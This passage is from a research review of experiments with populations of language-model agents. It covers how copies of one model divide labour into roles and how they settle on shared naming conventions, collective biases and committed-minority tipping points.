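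Copies of one model can stay alike even when they are supposed to be a team. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) had one model play all three members of a team that solved competition mathematics problems. The Planner broke the problem down, the Executor worked out an answer, and the Reviewer checked it. In a second version, the researchers removed the role instructions. The agents still took turns and could read each other's messages, but their prompt described them only as three agents solving the problem together.

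When the agents had assigned roles, all three gave their own final answer in at most 12.0% of first cycles (a cycle is one turn for each agent). Without roles, they did so in at least 84.6%, whichever of three models the agents ran on. The Planner changed most, rarely giving an answer when its instructions forbade it but nearly always giving one otherwise.

The new prompt is partly responsible, because it also instructed every agent to give its current best answer. The researchers therefore checked the work behind the answers. For two of the models, the numbers in the Planner's and Executor's messages overlapped much more without roles, which suggests the Executor was redoing the Planner's calculations. For the third, most of the Planner's reasoning was missing from the logs. A language model that judged a sample of cycles found no division of labour in at least 85.7% of those without roles.

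The agents also had little reason to divide the work, since one copy could solve the whole problem. Removing the roles did not make the team's first answer less accurate for any model, and for one model accuracy rose by five percentage points. A division was also hard to enforce. When Yang and colleagues gave the Planner a message format with no space for an answer, it sometimes did the Executor's calculations anyway.

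An assigned role can still make a copy act very differently. After a wrong answer, the team could submit another to an evaluator that knew the solution and gave hints, but only if the third agent approved. When this agent was a Gemma 4 model in the Reviewer role, it refused in 75% of the later cycles in which its instructions allowed approval, compared with 4% when it had no role. Teams with roles corrected 22% of their wrong first answers, compared with 61% for teams without roles. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, and the share of corrected answers rose from 20% to 61%.

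### Roles that change and roles that last

When agents can see what remains to be done, they may choose roles without instructions and drop them once the task is over. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran more than 25,000 tasks, such as reviewing software security or planning a switch between computer systems, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful design, the agents acted in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of earlier agents, then either chose a role and contributed or sat the task out.

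Groups of eight agents invented roles with 5,006 different names in total, and 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 115 in one set of ten tasks. Dochkina's Role Stability Index was close to zero, meaning that agents took on new roles for each task instead of settling into one.

Dochkina gives no formula for the index, so it is unclear whether an agent that calls itself a "security analyst" in one task and a "security reviewer" in the next counts as having changed roles. Counting role names has the same problem. Groups of 64 agents used 5,010 names, only four more than groups of eight, so the count is a poor measure of how finely a group divides its work.

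In another of Dochkina's designs, the index was 0.750 for groups of four and 0.906 for groups of 64. The agents had skill profiles that developed over time, and the system assigned parts of each task to the agents with the most suitable skills. An agent that had built up a skill was therefore likely to get the same kind of work again, so the lasting roles came at least partly from how the system assigned work.

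*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting specialization in a simulated village where nobody assigned the work. Two families of six agents and six agents without family produced three resources over 30 rounds. In each round, the agents formed communities, discussed their plans and decided how to divide their own labour. Each community then pooled its output and distributed it according to its members' preferences. When all agents began with equal skills, a score called division lock-in reached 0.972 out of 1.

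Lock-in does not measure how much the agents differ from one another. The formula takes the cosine similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences for the three resources, then averages over the agents. Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues describe lock-in as the similarity between an agent's skills and its labour. Either way, the learning rule has a large influence on the result:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + ℓ(t).

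Here s is an agent's skill with a resource, and ℓ is the share of its labour spent on that resource in the round. An agent starts with a skill of 2 in each resource. If it divides its labour 60%, 30% and 10% for 30 rounds, its skills become 20, 11 and 5, almost the same proportions as its labour. If lock-in compares skills with labour, any agent that keeps dividing its labour the same way will therefore score close to 1, even if it divides it equally. A village in which everyone does the same work will also score close to 1.

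If lock-in compares skills with preferences, a high score means agents mostly produced what they themselves wanted. The program drew each agent's preferences at random at the start and wrote them into its prompt, so the agents had equal skills but were not identical. Even before doing any work, an agent with equal skills and random preferences would score about 0.83 on average. Ji and colleagues report 0.833 for the last rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the score this formula would give if those agents had not specialized at all.

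The learning rule also makes the score look stable. An agent's three skills add up to 35 before the last round, which raises that total by only one, so the agent's score would hardly move even if it switched to different work. Greater skill raises output too, which rewards agents for repeating the same work. That is a reasonable assumption about work, but it means the village's rules favour specialization from the start.

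Ji and colleagues removed the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity to test how much the agents' social reasoning contributed. Lock-in with their main model was 0.979 without them and 0.971 with them, so the agents did not need the modules to settle into their work. The modules did affect whom the agents worked with, since 6.9% of work proposals crossed family lines with them and 0.7% without them.

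### Cleaners and eaters

In all of these experiments the model's weights stayed fixed, but in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) gave each agent its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays the same. One of their games, Cleanup, has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and the team scores by eating them, so some agents must clean while others eat.

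Before training, the agents were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they behaved almost identically. They fired the river-cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions, but they never turned towards the dirt first, and the team ate no apples.

Mao and Perrault then gave the seven agents a menu of currently possible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and rewarded them all for the number of apples the team ate. Three agents became eaters and ate 57 to 60 apples each, three became cleaners and ate none, and one hardly moved. No prompt mentioned these roles. The eaters' counts total about 175 apples, almost twice the team's average of 93 per episode, so they may come from an unusually good run. The researchers checked the division of roles in only one training run.

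When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.10 apples. Training on cleaners' and eaters' decisions changed the same weights, so the agents stayed alike and could not fill both roles at once. Sharing an adapter did little harm in Commons Harvest, where all agents can gather apples in the same way. The team collected 90 apples in that game, compared with 96 with separate adapters.

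Agents with separate adapters did not always divide up roles, however. In one version of Cleanup, where agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples, and which agent ate the most changed from episode to episode.

### What makes roles appear and last

The table compares these studies with Project Sid.

| Study | What the agents started with | What the researchers measured | Result | How long differences lasted |
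|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | Same traits, memories and goal; information about others | Roles inferred from subgoals; actions | Farmers, miners, guards and others | Most of a 20-minute run |
| Takata and colleagues, 2024 | No goal or memory | Personality test, messages, movement | Five personality types | Tested only at steps 0 and 100 |
| Takata and colleagues, 2025 | No memory or task; a bar that gets crowded | Attendance, movement, messages | Attendance just above the limit; one agent that made room | Mostly varied with the situation |
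| Mori and Johnson | Different personality prompts; limited places | Overcrowding, types of behaviour | Frequent overcrowding; three types | 30 to 100 rounds |
| El Kandoussi | Names and a shared project | Similarity of behaviour profiles | 0.85 for copies, 0.56 for mixed models | About 11 messages per agent |
| Yang and colleagues | A shared problem, with or without roles | Who gave a final answer | Little division of labour without roles | First cycle of each problem |
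| Dochkina | A task and others' finished work | Role names, stability index | Many self-chosen roles | One task |
| Ji and colleagues | Equal skills, different preferences | Lock-in of skills | 0.972 | 30 rounds, partly because of the learning rule |
| Mao and Perrault | Separate adapters, shared reward | Apples eaten, places visited | Three eaters, three cleaners, one nearly idle | Stored in the trained weights |

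The studies used different models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare directly, but some changed one condition at a time. Altera's ablation showed that information about other agents mattered, and Dochkina's comparison of designs suggests that the kind of information matters too. Groups of eight agents scored 0.724 out of 1 for solution quality when each agent could read the finished work of those before it. They scored 0.510 when all announced their intended roles at once before deciding, and 0.503 when all chose at once with only a record of past roles. Dochkina attributes the last score to agents duplicating one another's roles. Pairs of copies that had to choose different targets at the same moment failed in a similar way.

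Some models may also be better than others at choosing roles. In a further test by Dochkina, groups using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when they chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones (0.594 compared with 0.574). Groups using GLM-5 did worse (0.519 compared with 0.574).

Agents that can see one another's work may still not divide it if they have no need to. Yang and colleagues' agents could read one another's solutions but still solved the same problem three times. Mao and Perrault tested the effect of need with two kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked. In the first, each of two cooks could make soup alone. After training, one cook did most of the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In the second, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered an average of 7.57 soups per episode by passing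 items across the counter, while neither cook delivered any when working alone.

Scarcity can have a similar effect, since every agent that enters a crowded bar makes it worse for the others. But at the bar, only the number of visitors matters, not which agents they are. The GPT-4o agents could keep attendance near the limit by coming and going, without any of them becoming a regular. A farmer who already has seeds, by contrast, has a reason to keep farming.

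Whether a role lasts also depends on what the agent retains from one step to the next. Project Sid's prompt favoured keeping the same subgoal, whereas Dochkina's agents chose their roles again for each task. One could test how much memory matters by swapping two agents' memories halfway through a run. If a farmer and a miner have the same weights, and their roles depend only on memory, they should swap jobs too. Mao and Perrault's cleaners and eaters should mostly keep their jobs after such a swap, because training stored the difference in their weights.

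## How does a population of copies settle on one convention?

Many tasks require agents to make the same choice rather than divide up work. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two copies that had to choose the same target succeeded every time at temperature 0, when both read identical prompts. Agents can't rely on identical prompts when the options are arbitrary letters, listed in a different order for each agent, and no letter stands out. They then have to reach a common choice through repeated play, which researchers study with the naming game.

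### The naming game

The game goes back to *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (Steels, 1995), in which five simulated agents on a grid started without any words and invented them to identify one another by name or position. Agents were less likely to change words that had recently worked well for them, so words became more stable as they spread. The agents agreed on hardly anything after 200 conversations, but after 500, all five used the same name for one of the agents.

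Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced the game to a few rules. A population of N agents has to name one object, and each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at first. At every step:

1. The program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
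3. If the hearer has that word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose the speaker knows "bo" and "ti" and the hearer knows "ti" and "ka". If the speaker says "bo", the hearer now knows three words. If the speaker says "ti", both keep only "ti".

This population always reaches consensus eventually. From any state, one agent could happen to speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. Everyone would then have only that word, and nothing could change afterwards. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) steps and has some probability p above zero, so the chance that the population still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

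The proof gives little information about how long consensus takes. In simulations with N agents, the number of steps grew as N^(3/2), so a population four times as large needed eight times as many. Agents first invent about N/2 different words, then collect one another's words while most conversations fail. If each agent has n words, the hearer knows the speaker's word with probability of about 2n/N. A success deletes about 2n words and a failure adds one, so the lists stop growing when the expected number of deletions per conversation, 4n²/N, is about 1. This happens when n is about half the square root of N. After that, one word takes over quite suddenly.

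People can also settle on a convention without a leader or a common plan. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had groups of 24 people name a picture of a face over the internet. In each round, two players chose names at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. They then saw only each other's choice, and nobody knew how large the group was. When any two players could be paired, one name spread to over 60% of the group by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 also agreed on a name, but groups in which each person met only four others did not.

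### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of a language model, instead of people, play a coordination game. Each population had 24 agents and a pool of ten letters to use as names. Two agents at a time each chose a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only one model in each population.

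Ashery and colleagues did not tell the agents that they were in a population. Their published prompt described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked which value Player 1 should pick, but the partner was actually a random agent each time. The prompt also listed both players' choices and the points from the agent's last five games. The program shuffled the list of letters to choose from for every agent in every game, so no letter could become the convention just by always coming first. The researchers had the model give its answer before its reasons because they worried that written reasons might influence the choice.

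An agent's best choice is the letter its partner is most likely to pick, since no letter has any other advantage. Agents that choose among ten letters at random match in a tenth of games and lose an average of 35 points per game, while agents in a population that has reached consensus gain 100. Agents earn these points for matching their partner, and no prompt rewards them for agreement across the population.

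All four models reached consensus. At first, most games failed and several letters were about equally popular, then one letter quickly took over. Three of the models had a shared letter by population round 15. A population round is 24 games here, so each agent had played about 30 games on average by then. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. It was also the only one that did badly on part of a comprehension test, because it often miscounted how many times a player had used a letter.

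Ashery and colleagues also varied the population size and the pool of letters in runs with Llama 3. Populations of up to 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. The 26-letter result is less impressive because agents with an empty record overwhelmingly picked A when it was available, so these populations had an obvious choice from the start. The ten-letter pool is the better test because it did not include A.

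The share of successful games rose much as it does in the minimal naming game with ten words, although the agents update their memories by different rules. An agent in the minimal game deletes every losing word after one success, while the language model's record keeps a failed game until five newer ones have replaced it.

### Why agreement is not automatic

Ashery and colleagues examined how Llama 3.1 played with only two letters, Q and M. In its first game, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The table shows what it picked in its second game.

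| First game (own choice, partner's choice) | Chance of Q next | Chance of M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, Q | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| M, M | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Q, M | 0.049 | 0.951 |
| M, Q | 0.995 | 0.005 |

On average, the agents kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched to their partner's letter after 97.3% of mismatches. This is reasonable for an agent that expects to meet the same partner again, as the prompt implies. But the partner usually switches too. If an agent with Q meets an agent with M and both switch, they swap letters, and the number of agents with each letter doesn't change.

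If agents always followed this rule, the population could never agree. Let n be the number of agents that will use M in their next game. Each game can go in one of three ways:

- Two M agents match and both keep M, so n stays the same.
- Two Q agents match and both keep Q, so n stays the same.
- An M agent and a Q agent swap letters, so n stays the same.

A population that starts with 12 agents on each letter would still have 12 on each after a million games, even though individual agents would keep switching. The population can reach consensus only if some agents break the rule, either by chance or because they remember more than one game.

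Chance alone would produce agreement slowly. Suppose agents remember only their last game, treat both letters alike, and switch after 97.3% of mismatches. Exactly one agent switches in 2 × 0.973 × 0.027, or about 5%, of games between a Q and an M, and n changes only in those games. When the population is evenly split, about half of the 24 games in a round are between a Q and an M, so n changes less than once per round, by one each time. A random walk from 12 to either 0 or 24 takes 144 such changes on average. Agreement would therefore take more than 200 rounds on average, and longer if agents sometimes abandoned a letter after a match.

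After a mismatch in the first game, Llama 3.1 was much more likely to stay with Q than with M. This bias would have pulled the population towards Q, yet all 40 populations settled on M, which makes chance errors an even worse explanation.

Longer memory changes how agents respond to a mismatch. In the third game, when the record contained two earlier games, Llama 3.1 copied its last partner less reliably. After a mismatch in the second game, it switched in 45 to 94% of cases, depending on what had happened in the first.

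Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, looked for a simple rule behind such choices. They had 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash play with the same payoffs and memories of two, five or ten games. The agents' choices fitted fictitious play well, a rule of choosing the name that past partners have used most often. This suggests that the agents were predicting their partners' choices rather than just repeating what had earned them points. The prompt encouraged this by instructing them to work out from their history which name was most likely to succeed.

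A simplified calculation shows how this rule can produce agreement. Suppose 60% of agents use M, and each agent adopts the letter that most of its last five partners used. If those partners are a random sample, the chance that at least three used M is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.68.

The share of agents using M rises from 60% to 68%. If all agents then refresh their memories and repeat the process, it rises to 81% and then 95%. Apart from chance variation, the share would stay at 60% if agents remembered only one game, or if they remembered two and broke ties at random. Chance is still needed to break an exactly even split, but after that the majority grows mostly because of memory.

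Longer memory can slow agreement, because an agent may keep responding to old games after the population has moved on. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's less centralized networks, agents with longer memories took more time to settle. A memory of five games doesn't guarantee consensus either. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured four models' response probabilities for every possible record of games with two words, then used them to simulate much larger populations. Nearly all of these populations converged, but large Llama populations often kept using both words when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

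### Agreement by luck

Agents can also agree without points or a rule about majorities. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a naming game in which only one agent learns from each exchange, so the two agents cannot swap names. If a listener with Q copies a speaker with M, both now have M. The number of M agents changes at random until it reaches zero or the whole population. This is drift, which is change that comes from random sampling rather than a preference for any option.

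In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability for every one of K labels, and all start at 1/K. The speaker draws a label at random from its own probabilities and says it. The listener then moves a fraction α of the way towards what it heard:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × message.

The message is 1 for the spoken label and 0 for the others. For example, suppose α is 0.2 and a listener gives Q and M equal chances. Hearing M raises its probability for M from 0.5 to 0.6. The listener is now more likely to say M itself, so one random draw can influence many later ones.

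If agents could send their full probabilities instead of a single label, no convention would form. Each agent would receive the same equal probabilities it already had. Because agents must pick one label, their choices vary at random, and this variation breaks the tie between labels.

Tanaka measures agreement with U, the sum of the squares of the labels' average probabilities across the population. U is 1/K when all labels are equally likely and 1 at consensus. It is also the chance that two random draws from the population's average probabilities give the same label. From an even start, the expected increase in U per exchange is

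α²/(mN²) × (1 − 1/K),

where m is the communication bandwidth, or how many labels the speaker draws and sends in one message. One listener out of N moves by a fraction α, so the population's average moves by something proportional to α/N, and U depends on its square. If the speaker sends more labels, they give a more accurate picture of its probabilities, and the noise falls in proportion to 1/m.

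The number of exchanges needed to bring U up to a chosen level U* is approximately

(mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)].

Doubling the population therefore quadruples the number of exchanges needed to reach agreement and doubles the number of population rounds. Doubling the bandwidth doubles both. Agents agree more slowly when they tell one another more because agreement here comes only from sampling errors, which better communication makes smaller.

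Tanaka tested these predictions on populations of N copies of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, with N from 2 to 32. The agents chose among three meaningless labels, such as "hdsad", remembered the last ten they had heard, and received no points. Early agreement grew at a rate roughly proportional to 1/N², and the number of exchanges needed for consensus rose nearly in proportion to N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, speakers sent m labels, with m from one to four, and the rate fell roughly as 1/m.

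These tests were small, with five trials for each model and population size. In the first test, each trial stopped after 30 population rounds, and the average consensus time included only trials that ended above the threshold of U = 0.9. Slow trials are more likely to be excluded in larger populations, so the true consensus time may increase more steeply with N than the reported averages do.

### Separating drift from preference

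A population may agree on a label by luck or because its agents slightly preferred that label. A single run can't distinguish these explanations. Tanaka's model implies that comparing populations of different sizes can help, because luck matters less as the population grows but a shared preference remains.

Suppose there are two labels, and a small bias h multiplies the odds that a speaker says the first one by e^h. The chance that the first label wins is then approximately

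1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

When Γ is close to zero, the population is about equally likely to settle on either label. When Γ is much larger than 1, the preferred label nearly always wins. The change happens at a population size of around α/(mh).

For example, if h is 0.01, an agent with no other reason to prefer either label says the first one 50.25% of the time. With α = 0.5 and one label per message, the first label wins about 54% of runs with eight agents, 73% with 50 agents, and practically all runs with 800. Few experiments with single agents would detect such a small preference, but it would decide the outcome in the largest population.

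To distinguish drift from a preference, researchers run the same game many times at several population sizes. If two labels each win about half the runs at every size, drift explains the result. If one label wins more often as the population grows, the agents have a preference. When Tanaka's GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but "Cat" consistently won with 800.

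The formula assumes that the bias stays the same throughout a run. Ashery and colleagues' agents showed no clear preference between Q and M in their first game but developed one as their records filled up, so a single value of h cannot fully describe them. Comparing population sizes is still informative in such cases. Flint and colleagues found that small populations quickly settled on whichever word gained an early lead, while populations above a certain size always settled on the same word if they agreed at all.

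### Listeners that make mistakes

Neither set of experiments shows what happens when a model misapplies the rules of the game. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, had a language model make one decision in the minimal game. An ordinary program stored the word lists and chose what the speaker said. The model saw the listener's list and the new word, and answered yes or no. If it answered yes, both agents kept only the new word. If it answered no, the listener added the word to its list unless it was already there.

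Two probabilities describe how a model plays this role. The first, π, is the probability that it answers "yes" to a word already on the list, and the second, φ, is the probability that it does so for a word that isn't. In the original game, π is 1 and φ is 0. Agents miss chances to drop rival words if π is lower, and listeners replace their whole list with a word they have never heard if φ is higher.

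De Nobili and colleagues calculated when a small majority grows in a very large population with two words, A and B. Let x be the share of agents that know only A, y the share that know only B, and z the share that know both. The lead of A over B, u = x − y, changes at the rate

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u.

The larger camp's lead grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive, where π is how often listeners accept words they know and φ is how often they wrongly accept words they don't. Listeners must therefore accept known words more than a third of the time if φ = 0, and more than two thirds of the time if φ = 0.5. Wrongly accepted words slow agreement because they let agents that know both words convert members of either camp, and the larger camp has more members who can be converted.

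The researchers measured both rates in populations of 150 agents at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

| Model | Yes to a known word (π) | Yes to an unknown word (φ) | Main effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Falls from about 1 to 0.55 | Starts at about 0.5 at temperature 2, then falls | Slower agreement |
| Mistral 7B | Close to 1 throughout | At most about 0.15, soon near 0 | Almost none |
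| Phi-3 14B | Falls from about 0.75 to 0.30 | Near 0 throughout | Shorter word lists |

For Llama at temperature 2, the early rates give 3(0.55) − 2(0.5) − 1 = −0.35, so small majorities shrink at first. They start growing once listeners accept fewer unknown words. Consensus took about four times as long at temperature 2 as at temperatures near zero.

Phi-3 was more surprising because its agents came closer to agreement at a higher temperature. At temperature 0.05, they collected up to 34 words each on average and had not agreed after 175,000 exchanges. At temperature 2, their lists never averaged more than four words and shrank to about one within roughly 10,000 exchanges, although the model missed even more chances to drop rival words. A few mistaken yeses may have helped by breaking deadlocks. However, a fit across several population sizes suggested that higher temperatures slowed Phi-3's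 agreement. De Nobili and colleagues also write that every model reached consensus at every temperature, which conflicts with their description of the run at 0.05.

The wording of the prompt makes it hard to call all these answers mistakes. The prompt was "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer, but the program counted it as a missed chance to agree. If the word is new, "yes" is sensible, but it made the listener delete every other word. Phi-3 may therefore have answered the question more sensibly than its low π suggests. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could change the rates, but they did not test one. The formula for when majorities grow doesn't depend on the wording, but the differences between models may.

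### What population size reveals about the mechanism

How consensus time grows with the population gives a further clue to how agents reach agreement.

| Study | Which agents can change after a game | Games needed when the population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Both | About 2 times as many |
| Baronchelli and colleagues | The hearer after a failure, both after a success | 2.8 times |
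| De Nobili and colleagues | The listener after a no, both after a yes | 2.4 to 3.1 times, depending on the model |
| Tanaka | The listener | About 4 times |

The figures are not strictly comparable. In the minimal game and in De Nobili and colleagues' version, larger populations invent more words and then have to get rid of them, but Ashery and colleagues' agents always had the same ten letters. De Nobili and colleagues also tested only populations of 50 to 150.

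Still, drift alone probably doesn't explain Ashery and colleagues' results, because it should have made their populations of 200 take many more population rounds to settle. They may have stayed fast because agents said their favoured label more often than their probabilities warranted. In Tanaka's model, this makes a small lead grow at a rate per round that does not depend on N. An agent that follows the majority of its last five partners overuses its favoured label in this way. The prompts may explain why the two experiments differed, since Ashery and colleagues told their agents to maximize their points in a game that rewarded matching, while Tanaka offered no reward.

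## Why do some conventions win, and what can overturn them?

A population choosing between two equally good names should settle on each about half the time. In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, one name often won far more than half the time, although single agents showed no clear preference. The researchers call it collective bias when a group settles on one of several equivalent options more often than expected by chance.

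The clearest results come from games with only two names, Q and M. For each of four models, the researchers first recorded which name an agent with no memory picked, then ran 40 populations of 24 agents until each population agreed on a name.

| Model | Single agents' first choice of M | Runs won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
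| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

In 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model, no model's first choices differed significantly from an even split. The tests could have missed a slight preference, but that would not explain the result for Llama 3, because its agents initially picked M slightly less than half the time and M still won every run.

### A preference that appears with memory

Ashery and colleagues traced the preference by measuring the probability that Llama 3.1 chose M after different records of earlier games. The probability was 0.508 with no record and 0.487 averaged over the four possible records of one game, and neither is statistically distinguishable from one half. Averaged over the eight most likely records of two games, it was 0.563, and that difference from one half is far too large to be chance.

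Comparing each record with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped, shows where the 0.563 comes from. An agent that treated the letters alike would choose M after one record as often as it chose Q after the mirror image. In each pair of letters below, the agent's own choice comes first and its partner's second.

| Record | Chance of M next | Mirror image | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
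| M, Q, then Q, M | 0.848 | Q, M, then M, Q | 0.451 |
| Q, Q, then Q, M | 0.936 | M, M, then M, Q | 0.841 |
| M, M, then M, M | 0.999 | Q, Q, then Q, Q | 0.989 |
| Q, M, then M, M | 1.000 | M, Q, then Q, Q | 0.996 |

In the top row, an agent failed to match its partner, switched to that partner's letter, and failed again with the next partner. It then switches to the last partner's letter with probability 0.848 if that letter is M, but only 0.451 if it is Q, so it is more likely to play M in both cases. This pair of records accounts for nearly four fifths of the preference for M in the third game. Such records are common because both agents usually switch after a mismatch, so about a quarter of agents have failed in this way after two games.

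Further games amplify the difference. When 56.3% of choices are M, two randomly paired agents match on M in 0.563², or 32%, of games and on Q in 0.437², or 19%. Agents almost always keep a letter that has just matched, so more of them keep M than Q. Their next partners see M more often, and its share rises again. Ashery and colleagues consider 0.563 a conservative estimate because in a real run some agents meet partners who have played more games and already favour M more strongly. These measurements show the contexts in which the model favours M but don't explain why it does.

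### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for collective bias is much weaker for Claude than for the Llama models. If Q and M were equally likely to win, 40 runs would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value, and it misses the usual 5% threshold. For Llama 2's split of 36 to 4, the probability is less than one in a million.

The result also depends on the names. With Llama 3, populations settled on X over Y and on Alice over Bob in all 40 runs each, but on F over J in only 24 of 40. If F and J were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. Forty runs are therefore too few to tell whether F and J are another case of collective bias, though Ashery and colleagues count them as one.

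In the game with ten letters, some letters also won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Llama 3 and 3.1 picked some letters significantly more often than others as their first choice, which may have contributed to their results. Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference in their first choice.

Biased outcomes also appeared with other prompts and names. Ashery and colleagues rewrote the rules as a short narrative and as a bulleted list, and replaced the letters with random six-character strings that agents initially chose about equally often. Llama 3 populations still favoured particular strings.

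Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests instead of just continuing a text. They again used two random strings. The model chose one of them with probability 0.506 when it had no record, 0.630 after one game and 0.592 after two. A preference can therefore appear without instruction tuning once the context contains a record.

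However, this check measured only single agents' responses, and a population of them might never have agreed on anything. After a match on the less favoured string, the untuned model repeated it only 46.6% of the time, whereas the tuned model repeated a matched letter about 99% of the time. The check therefore supports the explanation that memory brings out a preference, but not the claim that untuned models form conventions.

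### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint and colleagues looked for collective bias in eleven pairs of more sensitive words, such as "man" and "woman". They simulated populations of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. The agents only had to choose the same word as each other, so a population that settled on "woman" had not expressed an opinion about women.

In populations of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference, as with Llama, where single agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

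In every case, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", yet "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word, even with only two agents. QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000 agents before the result was certain.

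Some of these preferences may have existed from the start. Flint and colleagues counted agents as neutral if their first choices were within roughly one percentage point of an even split. Tanaka's model of drift implies that a preference this small can decide the outcome in a population of 1,000. A small fixed preference cannot explain a reversal, though, because a fixed preference for "straight" would only make "straight" more likely to win. Flint and colleagues note that the minimal naming game, in which agents have a fixed preference, produces amplification but neither of the other two effects.

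The researchers call these results "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between a group's choice and its members' initial preferences. In AI safety, misalignment usually means a departure from human values. A population that reversed a harmful preference would still count as misaligned in the researchers' sense.

Flint and colleagues simulated most of these populations from the models' measured responses. They also ran live populations for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results agreed closely with the simulations. Bias also grew with population size in a variant where agents exchanged short reasons for their choices.

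Group size may also affect how individual agents respond. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's chance of choosing an opinion depended on the group's current opinion, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In the three models tested, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups would then be at least as likely as smaller ones to hold an opinion that their members would not choose alone.

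### Basins of attraction

Groups of 1,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "African" over "White". But calculations by Flint and colleagues imply that a very large population already using "White" would keep using it, and that if a few agents tried "African", they would soon switch back.

A population is like a ball on a landscape with two valleys. The ball's position represents what all the agents currently remember, and the bottom of each valley represents agreement on one word. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of positions from which the ball rolls down to it. Every new population starts from the same position, with empty memories. In a small population, chance pushes the ball around enough that it may end up in either valley. In a large one, the random pushes mostly cancel out, so the ball rolls into the same valley every time.

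Agreement on a word can also be unstable, meaning that even a tiny deviation leads the population away from it. For Llama, agreement on "White" over "African" is unstable, so a few deviating agents would eventually lead the population to "African". Agreement on either "less" or "more" is also unstable, which explains why large Llama populations kept using both.

Basins differ in width and in how strongly they pull a population back. Ashery and colleagues started populations in agreement on M and added one agent that always played Q. Llama 3 agents did not normally stray from M, but with this agent present, some briefly had records containing only matches on Q. Llama 3.1 agents strayed more often, even without the added agent, but the resulting records strongly favoured a return to M. Occasional deviations are therefore a poor guide to how easily a convention can change.

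### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues tested how hard a convention was to overturn. They filled every agent's memory with successful games on one letter, then made some agents play the other letter in every game. These agents form a committed minority, and the smallest number that makes everyone else switch is the critical mass. Project Sid's tax influencers also promoted a fixed position, but they argued for it instead of only repeating a letter.

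| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
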